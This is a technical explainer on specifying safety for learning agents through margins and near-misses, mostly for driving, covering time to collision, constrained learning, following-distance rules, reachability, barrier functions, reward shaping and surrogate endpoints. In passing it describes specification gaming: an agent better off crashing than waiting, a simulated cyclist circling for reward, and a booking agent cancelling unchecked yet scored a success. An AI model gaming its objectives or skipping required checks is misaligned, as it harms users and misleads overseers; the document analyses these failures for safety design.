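# Specifying agent safety by margins and near-misses instead of outcomes

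## Penalising harm or penalising nearness to harm

A safety specification is the part of an AI agent's rules or training signal that sets out what the agent must avoid. It can penalise harm itself or nearness to harm. For example, an agent learning to drive a car could lose points for every crash, or it could lose points whenever it is less than 2 seconds from hitting another road user, assuming that neither changes speed or direction. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes both kinds of penalty in published driving research. The penalty for nearness is sometimes fixed and sometimes grows as the time to collision shrinks.

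Suppose this agent makes a million trips through city junctions, crashes on two of them, and drops below the 2-second mark on 20,000. These figures are invented, though the crash rate is realistic. *The Malmö Study* (Grayson, Hydén and colleagues, 1984) gives crash and traffic counts for three Swedish junctions, which work out to roughly 0.7 to 1.8 reported crashes per million vehicles.

The crash penalty produces a signal on two trips. The other 999,998 score zero, whether the car kept a long gap throughout or stopped centimetres from a pedestrian. Abouelazm and colleagues list this as a weakness of the crash penalty, and add that its simplest version treats a low-speed scrape the same as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. The 2-second penalty produces a signal on 20,000 trips. Some of those will be false alarms, such as a slow roll up to a queue at the lights. If the penalty is flat, the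 agent may be penalised no more for a crash than for a moment at 1.9 seconds. The 2-second penalty also misses a cyclist who clears the car's path just before the car gets there, because the two were not on course to collide.

The crash penalty is an outcome constraint, a safety rule that counts only the harm itself. The 2-second penalty is a margin constraint. A margin is a measured distance from harm, in space, time, braking effort or probability, and a margin constraint penalises or forbids margins below a set threshold. The threshold can also be in metres. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, lists a moderate penalty for letting a pedestrian inside a safety buffer. A near-miss is an event in which no harm happened, but harm was close or nothing was in place to prevent it. Near-misses and small margins can both serve as surrogates,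 which are frequent, measurable quantities that stand in for a rare harm.

### Measuring closeness in time

The 2-second rule uses time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. A car 20 m behind a slower one and closing at 10 m/s has a TTC of 20/10 = 2 s. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed TTC as the unit of an objective danger scale. In a typical encounter, TTC falls to a minimum and rises again once somebody brakes or swerves. Hayward used this minimum to measure how close the encounter came to a crash. Swedish researchers instead measure TTC when the evasive action starts. According to *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* (Davis, Hourdos and Xiong), the early Swedish work classed a conflict as serious when this value was under 1.5 s.

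A traffic conflict, in this literature, is an encounter in which road users would crash unless one of them changed speed or direction. The cyclist who just clears the car's path does not fit that definition, and time to collision (TTC) is undefined for the pair. Post-encroachment time (PET) does measure such encounters, as the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If the cyclist leaves the crossing point at 3.0 s and the car arrives at 4.2 s, the PET is 1.2 s. Later work credits the measure to Allen, Shin and Cooper (1978), in *Analysis of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*. An observer can measure PET only once the second road user has arrived, so it suits scoring a finished trip better than warning an agent during one. *Surrogate Safety Measures from Traffic Simulation Models*, a project for the US Federal Highway Administration, listed TTC and PET among the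 best surrogates, along with deceleration rate, maximum speed and speed differential.

### Rewards, costs and limits

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings (for a car, the positions and speeds of nearby traffic), takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward.

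A designer can write safety into the reward as a penalty, as in the two specifications above, but the agent can then trade safety against the other terms in the reward. Abouelazm and colleagues repeat an example from Knox and colleagues in which a stationary obstacle blocks the road. If the agent loses 1 point for each second it stands still and 100 points for a crash, then after waiting more than 100 seconds it would have lost fewer points by driving into the obstacle at the start.

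A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two accounts apart. It is a learning problem in which the agent maximises reward while its expected total cost stays under a limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing the constraint. One of the most popular, without discounting, is:

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

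Here r is the reward and c the cost at each step, T is the number of steps in a trip, E is the average over many trips, and d is the cost limit. Many researchers also discount, giving later steps less weight. The limit then has to be on the discounted scale, as *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100, so a limit of 150 would have no effect.

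The CMDP does not specify what the cost should measure. An indicator cost is 1 when the harm or violation occurs and 0 otherwise. If the harm is a crash that ends the trip, the constraint limits the expected number of crashes per trip. The probability of a crash can't exceed that number, so setting d to 0.001 keeps it to at most one in a thousand trips. A proximity cost becomes positive near the harm, before it occurs. One simple version is (2 − TTC)/2 whenever TTC is under 2 s, which gives 0 at the threshold, 0.5 at one second and 1 at contact. The two categories overlap a little, since a flat cost of 1 for every step under 2 s is both an indicator of the margin violation and a proximity cost that starts before any crash.

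Recent driving agents often combine the two penalties. *CARGO* (2026), a training method for cooperating automated cars, adds a 0-or-1 collision cost to a TTC cost for the nearest vehicles in front and behind, each with its own weight, and limits the expected total. The agent can therefore reach the limit through one crash or through many short gaps, and the weights determine how many short gaps count as much as one crash. *BAP-SRL* (2026), which plans a vehicle's motion at intersections, pairs a cost on impact with a continuous TTC-based cost, because a cost on crashes alone gives the learner no signal until one happens. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend a similar mixture.

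The limit in a CMDP applies to an average. Suppose d allows one step per trip below the 2-second mark. An agent that makes 99 trips with no steps below the mark and then spends 100 steps below it on the next trip meets the limit exactly. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about an industrial process with a maximum temperature, where the constraint offers a statistical assurance but does not prohibit individual violations.

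The stricter alternative is a rule that must hold in every state, so that the cost at each step stays under a threshold. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) puts collision avoidance in this class, since whether two cars collide depends on where they are now, not on how well previous trips went. It also distinguishes methods that obey the rule only after training from those that obey it during training too. Such a rule may be impossible to keep when it concerns a margin, because TTC can fall below 2 s whatever the agent does if another driver cuts in sharply.

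### The island task

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an early suite of test problems from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, includes a rule about distance that applies in every state. A simulated robot moves around an island made of square cells. It earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell, loses 1 point per step, and breaks if it enters the water. At each step it also receives its distance to the nearest water cell, counted in horizontal and vertical moves, and this distance must stay above zero both during and after learning.

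This rule forbids only the water, since the distance is zero nowhere else. The task is still an early margin specification, because the distance reading gives the agent a measure of its safety on every step where nothing goes wrong. Raising the threshold from zero to one would make the rule a full margin constraint, which would also forbid the cells along the shore.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but entered the water more than 100 times while learning. Neither had a way to treat the distance to the water as a constraint, so the distance had no effect. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reused the island environment and added the distance to the state that the agent learns from. With it, a related algorithm called DQN learned to rate cells near the water as poor and cells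 further away as good, explored efficiently and found the best route. Without it, the agent explored less and settled on a worse route. The improvement came from the added information, as the rule was unchanged. Researchers still use the task, for instance in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025).

Another problem in the same suite illustrates a different reason to keep a distance. The agent learns to get past a lake of lava, and the researchers then test it on a map where the crossing has moved by one cell. Both algorithms did badly, and in some runs the agent headed straight for the lava. As one remedy, Leike and colleagues propose that the agent stay as far from the lava as the training map allows, which would protect it against changes it cannot sense in time.

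### Three kinds of near-miss

On a grid, nearness to harm is measured in cells. Elsewhere, people use "near-miss" to mean at least three things: physical closeness, the effort needed to avoid harm, and a missing safeguard.

TTC and PET measure how physically close two road users came to each other, in metres or seconds, regardless of what either did about it.

Evasive effort is how hard somebody had to brake or steer. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, a US project with instrumented cars, used it to define a near-crash, which requires a rapid manoeuvre that "approaches the limit of the vehicle capabilities" (quoted by Davis and colleagues). The same TTC can demand very different effort at different speeds. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the steady braking needed to stop in time is the speed divided by twice the TTC. At a TTC of 2 s, a car moving at 2 m/s needs 0.5 m/s²,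 which a passenger would hardly notice, while a car moving at 30 m/s needs 7.5 m/s², close to an emergency stop. *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* (Laureshyn and Várhelyi, 2018), a manual for roadside observers, therefore grades a conflict by speed as well as time. A higher speed makes a crash both harder to avoid and more harmful.

A safeguard can be missing even when nothing physically moves. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026), an audit of software agents that handle airline bookings, describes a customer who asks to cancel a reservation and says they made it that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent cancels without checking the booking date, and the customer happens to be telling the truth. Cancelling is a mutating tool call, an action by a software agent that changes stored data or the outside world. A test that compares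 only the final database with the correct one counts this as a success, even though the same conduct would have broken the airline's policy if the customer had been lying.

Only physical closeness has a natural distance, which shrinks continuously and reaches zero at contact. Braking effort has a scale, but the point where a crash becomes unavoidable depends on the car, the tyres and the road surface, so a designer has to compare the effort needed with the effort available. The booking agent's lapse has no scale, because the agent either checked the date or did not. A designer can count skipped checks, or estimate the probability of harm from how often customers misstate the date, but cannot get that probability from the episode alone.

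### The severity pyramid

Road-safety researchers began using surrogates for practical reasons. Laureshyn and Várhelyi note that crashes at any one site are few and vary by chance, that many go unreported, and that people get hurt while researchers wait for enough data. Conflicts are far more common than crashes, but observing enough of them takes longer now that roads are safer. Thirty hours of observation at a junction was once enough for an analysis, but more recent work found 75 to 80 hours barely enough.

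Estimating crashes from conflicts relies on the severity pyramid. In Christer Hydén's 1987 version for traffic, ordinary encounters form the base. Above them are potential, slight and serious conflicts, then damage-only crashes, then slight, severe and fatal injuries at the tip. Davis and colleagues trace the idea to H. W. Heinrich's work on industrial accidents, which conjectured that the levels occur in stable proportions. If they do, the expected number of crashes is the number of conflicts multiplied by a crash-to-conflict ratio. Early Swedish studies estimated that ratio at about 1 crash per 100,000 serious conflicts. At that rate, a junction with 200,000 serious conflicts a year should see about two crashes a year, and a new layout that halved the conflicts should prevent one of them.

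The calculation and the case for surrogates both assume that minor and serious events share causes and occur in stable ratios. Researchers have since challenged both assumptions with recordings from inside cars. If the ratio varies between junctions, a junction with fewer conflicts may still have more crashes. If the causes differ, an agent could learn to avoid every short following gap and still have crashes that begin in other ways, such as when another driver runs a red light from the side. Training is also more likely to change the ratio than counting conflicts from the roadside is, because penalising short margins changes the driving that produced the ratio.

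## Theory: learning to avoid rare harms and building in a margin

Road-safety researchers turned to conflicts because any one junction has too few crashes to measure its safety. An agent that learns from a crash penalty alone faces the same shortage. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) quantifies the problem and concludes that designers should enforce safety outside the learned part of the system. Designers usually do this with a rule about margins, and several such rules have mathematical guarantees that hold only under stated assumptions.

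### Why rare crashes are hard to learn from

Take an agent that is learning to overtake. A trip without a crash earns between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre goes, and a trip with a crash earns −r. If the agent crashes with probability p per trip, crashes lower its average reward by p × r.

Suppose p is one in a million and r is 1,000. Crashes then reduce the agent's reward by an average of 0.001 per trip. If a reckless style of driving completes more overtakes and so gains 0.3 per trip, training will favour it. To outweigh that gain, the penalty r has to exceed 0.3/p, or 300,000. In general, the penalty has to be on the order of 1/p, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call for one much larger than that.

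Such a large penalty makes the reward erratic. Variance measures the spread of the reward, as the average squared distance from its mean, and here nearly all of it comes from crashes:

variance ≈ p × r²

If a crash has probability p per trip and the penalty is r = 1/p, the variance is about 1/p. For p of one in a million, the penalty is a million and the variance is about a million. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is then about 1,000, even though all but one trip in a million earn between −1 and 1. The average over n trips has a standard error of 1,000/√n. To tell apart two driving styles that differ by 0.3, a designer might want a standard error of 0.1, which takes 100 million trips, whereas 100 would be enough if there were no crashes.

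Lowering the penalty reduces the variance, but it does not help the agent learn about crashes. The relative error in the estimated crash cost is about one over the square root of the number of crashes observed, whatever the value of r. Reducing the error to 10% takes 100 crashes, which again means 100 million trips.

The agent may also drive for a long time before its first crash. It has a 37% chance of completing a million trips without one, and needs about three million for a 95% chance of at least one. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) shows that 1/p test trips cannot reliably distinguish a car that crashes with probability p from one that never crashes. Checking the paper's target of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting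 the test again.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, generalise the problem to any learner for which only a small share of the data carries information about safety. If that share is one in a million, estimates from all the data have at least a million times the variance of estimates that ignore the uninformative part. This figure depends on ordinary data producing updates about as large as critical data do, an assumption that is most plausible early in training, when a network's parameters are still random. They also argue that the learner needs near-misses as well as crashes, because it has to compare escapes with failures.

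The rate of near-misses is far easier to estimate than the rate of crashes. In the earlier junction example, the agent left a gap of less than 2 seconds on 20,000 trips in a million. A penalty of 50 for each of those trips gives the same average penalty per trip as a penalty of a million for one crash in a million trips. The variance per trip is only about 50, so estimating the average to a standard error of 0.1 takes about 5,000 trips instead of 100 million. But this estimates how often the agent leaves short gaps, not how often it crashes.

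### Learning from the states before a crash

The 2016 paper presents 1/p trips as a minimum for any learning algorithm. That minimum is reasonable for a learner that starts every trip in ordinary traffic and sees only how the trip ends, but a designer who can start trials partway to a crash may need far fewer trials.

Suppose a crash requires six stages in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance of following the one before. The designer runs 1,000 short trials from each stage, 6,000 in all, and about 100 of each thousand reach the next stage. Multiplying the six estimated chances gives the crash probability to within about 23%. Reaching the same accuracy by counting crashes would take more than 18 million whole trips.

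Temporal difference learning, a standard family of reinforcement learning methods, links states in a similar way by updating each state's estimate from the estimate for the state that follows. Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, proved that in the systems they studied, the data needed to count rare events directly can grow exponentially with the number of states, while the data needed by a temporal difference method grows only polynomially. Their proof covers evaluating a fixed policy in a system with finitely many states, which is easier than improving the policy. It also requires trials that start from every state, including the dangerous ones. Nearness to harm is useful information here even though nothing penalises it, much as the distance reading helped the agent in the island task.

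In simulation, designers can create dangerous states on purpose. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) trains an adversary to control the agent's surroundings and cause failures often enough to measure. The result then depends on the simulator. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out in the 2017 paper that a simulator can give an accurate crash rate for one policy and a wrong one for the next, for instance if the new policy makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and the simulator doesn't model that confusion.

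Their 2016 remedy was to split the agent into a learned part and a planner with fixed rules. The learned part chooses goals, such as a target speed and which cars to let through. The planner turns these goals into a path, and it rejects any path that leaves the road or passes close to another vehicle's predicted position at almost the same time. This margin constraint applies on every trip, however rare crashes are. The designer still has to set the size of the margin.

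### The safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model in the 2017 paper, derives the margin from a worst case. Its simplest rule concerns one car following another in a single lane. The leader brakes hard without warning. The follower takes a response time ρ to react, during which it may even be accelerating at a rate a, and then brakes until it stops. The follower must keep at least this distance:

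d = v·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

Here v is the follower's speed and v_f is the leader's. The follower brakes at b_min or harder, and the leader brakes no harder than b_max. The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before braking, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the leader's. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

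The table applies the formula to two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s and an acceleration of 3 m/s².

| Follower's braking (m/s²) | Leader's braking (m/s²) | Follower's travel before braking (m) | Follower's braking distance (m) | Leader's braking distance (m) | Required distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 15 | 83 | 75 | 23 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 124 | 56 | 83 |
| 6 | no limit | 15 | 83 | 0 | 98 |

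Only the assumptions about braking differ between rows. At 30 m/s, 23 m is a gap of 0.8 s and 83 m is a gap of 2.8 s. In the last row, the follower treats the moving car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because it would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to settle the values.

The rule also covers a case that time to collision (TTC) misses. When one car follows another at the same speed, the gap isn't closing, so TTC gives no warning even at 5 m. RSS classifies that gap as dangerous because the follower could not stop in time if the leader braked.

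The guarantee holds for a whole trip by induction. The follower starts at a safe distance. Whenever the distance becomes too short, the follower must respond as in the worst case above, and the formula ensures that it either regains a safe distance or stops without touching the leader. The same argument applies the next time the distance becomes too short. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, and showed that the rule is safe and optimal in the direction of travel under its model of motion.

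RSS is meant to keep the car from ever causing a crash. The car can still be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop other cars from driving into it. The rule on following distance ensures only that the car does not hit the one ahead.

### The reachability value

The following distance is worked out for one manoeuvre. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, applies similar reasoning to any system whose motion the designer can describe with equations. It starts from a margin h(s), which gives each state s a signed distance from harm, negative once harm has occurred. The reachability value V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will ever reach from that state under the best possible control:

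V(s) = max over policies of (min over time of h)

It can also be written one step at a time, as in *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots:

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over actions of V(next state) }

In other words, the value is the present margin or the best value the agent can reach next, whichever is smaller.

A car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 75 m to stop. If it is 60 m from a stationary lorry and has no room to steer around it, its margin is 60 m, but its reachability value is −15 m because it is 15 m short of the distance it needs to avoid a crash. At 90 m, the value would be 15 m. A rule that requires a margin of 50 m would accept the car at 60 m, whereas a rule that requires a positive reachability value would have made it brake earlier.

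The calculation treats other traffic, wind and similar influences as an opponent that acts as harmfully as it can within set limits. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The first aircraft has to avoid every state from which the second could bring them within five miles, whatever the first does. The opponent can adapt to the agent's control at every instant, so the guarantee covers the worst case.

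This guarantee requires known equations of motion and a known limit on the disturbance. It also takes a lot of computation, because the standard method divides the range of each state variable into a grid. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points and six need a trillion.

Researchers therefore often estimate the value by reinforcement learning. The one-step equation does not suit this as it stands, because repeated updates may fail to settle on a single answer. The usual fix is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Written for a margin, and with the agent following a given policy, the version in *λ-Reachability* (2026) becomes:

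V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·min{ h(s), V(next state) }

As γ approaches 1, this recovers the true worst margin, but at lower values the result can be wrong. Suppose an agent is two steps from a harm it can no longer avoid, with margins of 10, 5 and then −1. The true value is −1, but with γ at 0.9 the equation gives 0.64, which would class the state as safe. With γ at 0.99 it gives −0.83. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) finds that earlier discounted methods change the meaning of the value in this way, and proposes an update that preserves the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Any learned value is still an estimate, and a survey, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), notes that a good estimate takes many samples, which are hard to collect if the agent has to stay safe while learning.

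In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a learned reachability value as the cost in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Their margin combines the distance between the outlines of the car and the obstacle with a measure of the car's stability, because a swerve that clears the obstacle can still end in a spin. They estimate the value from recordings of a real car driven at its limits.

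When events are random, the same policy can produce many different trips from one state, so there is no single worst margin. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) estimates the probability that the agent will ever violate the constraint. In *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017) estimate the probability that every state on a trip is safe, and run a policy on the real system only if this is high enough. They approximate this probability by multiplying together the probabilities that each step is safe. A hundred steps that are each 99.9% safe give a trip that is about 90% safe, and adding one step with a 50% chance of harm halves that figure.

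### The control barrier condition

A control barrier function is a margin with a limit on how fast it may shrink. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition as:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that is zero when the margin is zero and increases with it. A simple choice is 0.5 per second times the margin. The margin may then shrink at up to 10 m/s when the agent is 20 m from the hazard, at up to 1 m/s when it is 2 m away, and not at all at contact. An agent that always meets this condition can keep approaching the hazard but never reaches it.

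The idea dates from the 1940s, when the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that a system stays in a safe region if its margin does not shrink at the boundary. Some later methods forbade the margin to shrink anywhere in the region, which would stop an agent from moving towards a hazard even from far away. The modern condition allows a fast approach at a distance and gradually lowers the allowed speed as the agent gets closer.

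In practice, a control barrier function works as a filter on another controller, which may be a learned policy. If the controller's proposed action meets the condition, the filter does not change it. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest action that does. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes control barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, an experimental jet.

The guarantee requires known dynamics in which the control input enters linearly. It also requires every state to have an available action that meets the condition, and distance alone does not ensure this for a car with ordinary brakes. The car 60 m from the lorry is closing at 30 m/s, exactly the limit of 0.5 × 60, so it meets the condition even though it can no longer stop in time. Because braking reduces speed only gradually, a moment later no available action will meet the condition.

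A better margin subtracts the stopping distance from the gap, which gives 60 − 75 = −15 m. This margin stays constant under full braking, so a car that starts with a positive margin always has an action that meets the condition. In this simple case, the margin equals the reachability value. Ganai and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to find a suitable function for more complicated systems, and that the functions people find can be too conservative.

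### Errors in the model and in sensing

The RSS following distance, the reachability value and the barrier condition all depend on a model of motion. Suppose a follower keeps 23 m from the leader, assuming that both cars can brake at 6 m/s², but worn tyres limit its braking to 4 m/s². If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower reacts as in the RSS worst case, they collide after about 3.4 s, with the follower closing at about 10 m/s, even though it obeyed the distance rule throughout the approach.

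They also depend on the true positions and speeds, while the agent has only sensor measurements. If the measurement error has a known limit, the designer can add it to the required distance or treat it as part of the disturbance, which makes the agent more cautious. Ames and colleagues show that a controller that obeys the barrier condition also steers the system back towards the safe region if noise or modelling errors push it out. This helps when the boundary is a cautious threshold but is of little use when crossing it means a collision.

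An agent cannot keep a safe distance from an object that its sensors miss altogether. In the 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore require at least two independent sensing systems for every object. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate sensing against their target of one fatality per billion hours. This estimate relies on the systems failing independently, so fog that blinds both at once would undermine it.

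### Potential-based shaping

Shaping adds a signal at each step to guide learning, and a particular form of it leaves the final goal unchanged. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a guess at how dangerous each state is, and adds this cost to every step from a state s to the next state s′:

γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a trip of T steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With discounting, the two cancel exactly, and only the ends remain. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total as:

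γ^T·Φ(final state) − Φ(start state)

If the potential is zero wherever a trip can end, the total is −Φ(start state), which no policy can change. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses this condition for finite trips. The table shows three trips from the same start, with no discounting and a penalty of 1 for a crash.

| Trip | Potential at each step | Shaping costs | Shaping total | Total with crash cost |
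|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide berth | 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0 | −0.1, +0.1, −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Near-miss | 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.2, 0 | +0.4, +0.3, −0.7, −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Crash | 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0 | +0.4, +0.3, −0.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

On the crash trip, the agent now receives costs of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 instead of 0, 0 and 1, so it gets most of the signal before the impact. The near-miss trip's total cost is still no higher than the wide-berth trip's. Shaping therefore helps an agent meet an outcome constraint but does not add a margin constraint.

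In a CMDP the designer has to move the cost limit by the same constant. If the original limit was 0.001 crashes per trip, the new one is 0.001 − 0.2 = −0.199, and the same policies meet it. If the designer leaves the limit at 0.001, the agent can crash on 20% of its trips and still comply. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) avoids this problem by shaping only the reward, for reaching the target and for comfort, and leaving the safety constraints unchanged.

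Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved that any other form of added reward can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. In a lecture on their paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recalls a well-known failure in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for approaching a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. With potential-based shaping, circling earns nothing because the total added reward is the same for every route.

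Potential-based shaping requires no knowledge of the dynamics, but it guarantees nothing about safety. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that it has the same effect as using the potential to set the learner's initial value estimates. A good potential can prevent many crashes in training, but the learner has to correct a bad one through experience. If the potential wrongly treats a dangerous state as safe, that experience may consist of rare crashes. The gain in learning speed also varies. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain on a humanoid robot, although potential-based shaping was less sensitive than ordinary shaping to the size of the shaping term.

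Suppose the whole safety cost is the change in distance, adding 1 for each metre the agent moves towards a hazard and subtracting 1 for each metre it moves away. These terms cancel in the same way, so the total is the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. A robot that starts 5 m from a chemical spill, drives through it and stops 5 m beyond adds 5 on the way in and subtracts 5 on the way out, for a total of 0. If it stops 8 m beyond, its total is −3, which in a CMDP could offset other violations.

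Removing the refund creates a different problem, because ten approaches from 20 m to 19 m would then add up to a penalty of 10, the same as one approach from 10 m to contact. To make the penalty depend on danger, the designer has to penalize the agent for being close, as a proximity penalty does.

### Summed costs and the worst margin of a trip

Proximity costs do not cancel each other out, but a CMDP still adds them up. If a mild intrusion has a cost of 0.1 and a crash has a cost of 1, ten mild intrusions count as much as one crash.

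Averaging over trips makes the imbalance worse. Suppose 20,000 trips in a million each contain ten mild intrusions, and one trip contains a crash. The intrusions add 0.02 to the average penalty per trip and the crash adds 0.000001, so training will respond almost entirely to the intrusions. The crash would need a penalty of 20,000 to count equally, and the agent would still have to learn about it from one trip in a million.

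Discounting can distort the sum further. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten decisions per second, a crash 50 seconds (500 steps) ahead counts for less than 0.007, about a fifteenth as much as one mild intrusion now.

The alternative is to score each trip by its worst moment. Ten mild intrusions then score 0.1, as do a thousand, and a crash scores 1, so no number of mild intrusions can add up to a crash. But as Ganai and colleagues point out, an agent trained this way can accumulate unlimited violations as long as each is smaller than the worst. Scoring by the worst moment also gives a weak training signal, because an agent that improves nine of its ten close passes but not the closest one gets the same score as before.

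Summing suits harm that builds up, such as exposure to a toxic gas or wear on a machine, while the worst margin suits a collision. In *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, So, Ge and Fan (2024) consider a task with both kinds of quantity, in which an agent must reach a goal and avoid unsafe states while using as little as possible of a resource such as fuel. They argue that a weighted sum of these aims can lead to the wrong policy. Their method instead adds the remaining budget and a flag to the agent's state. The flag is set if the agent is ever unsafe, and no later saving or wide margin can clear it.

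Ganai and colleagues use the two kinds of score in different situations. When the agent can avoid every violation, they require it to do so and let it maximise reward within that limit. When some violation is unavoidable, they minimise the discounted sum of costs, which reflects both the size and the number of violations. Minimising this sum also leads the agent back to a state where it can stay safe, if it can reach one.

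## Theory: why a good predictor of harm can fail as a target

A margin constraint makes an agent safer only if widening the margin reduces harm. A correlation between short margins and crashes in ordinary driving is not enough to show this, because training an agent on margins changes how it drives.

Predictive validity is how well a surrogate forecasts the rate of harm when nobody is optimising the surrogate. Validity under intervention is whether a change that improves the surrogate also reduces the harm. A small causal diagram shows how a surrogate can have one without the other.

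```
agent's choice ─────► margin ─────► harm
      │                              ▲
      └──────── other routes ────────┘
```

In the earlier junction example, the agent left 20,000 short gaps and had two crashes in a million trips, or one crash per 10,000 short gaps. Suppose it halves the number of short gaps by braking abruptly. This should prevent one crash per million trips, but if the abrupt braking also causes 1.5 additional rear-end crashes per million trips, the total rises from 2 to 2.5. A study of the old driving would have found that short gaps predicted crashes well, but it would not have revealed the new rear-end crashes.

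A surrogate can also predict harm without causing it. Distracted drivers leave short gaps and run red lights, so short gaps would predict red-light crashes, but a device that kept the gap wide would not prevent those crashes.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Clinical researchers face the same problem when they judge a drug by a blood test or a scan instead of waiting to count deaths. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate endpoint as a measurement for which a valid test of "these treatments do not differ" is also a valid test of the same claim about the true endpoint. The paper turns this into two conditions, which must hold throughout the trial:

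risk of death, given the surrogate's history and the treatment = risk of death, given the surrogate's history alone

risk of death, given the surrogate's history ≠ risk of death without that information

The second condition is predictive validity. The first is much stricter because the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the risk of death. Prentice also excludes treatments that change the surrogate in ways whose effects on the average risk exactly cancel out. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* gives a common restatement with four criteria, which adds that the treatment must affect both the surrogate and the true endpoint.

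Whether a surrogate qualifies depends on the treatments being compared. Prentice's example is smoking history, which might serve as a surrogate for lung cancer when comparing education programmes, but not when comparing drugs meant to prevent the cancer directly. For a driving agent, the first condition means that once the margins on a trip are known, the crash risk does not depend on which policy was driving. Margins fail this condition if two policies keep identical margins but one brakes less reliably.

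The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested a surrogate that looked sound. After a heart attack, extra beats from the heart's lower chambers are a risk factor for sudden death, and several drugs suppress them. At least one drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the 2,309 patients who tried them, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Researchers then randomly assigned these 1,727 patients to the drug that had suppressed their extra beats or a placebo, so every patient compared had already responded to treatment. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported final counts of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

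Less serious events gave no warning either, since fainting and non-fatal runs of rapid heartbeat were about equally common in the two groups. A second trial, of a third drug, moricizine, also stopped early. In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it. The long-term phase showed no benefit, with 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010).

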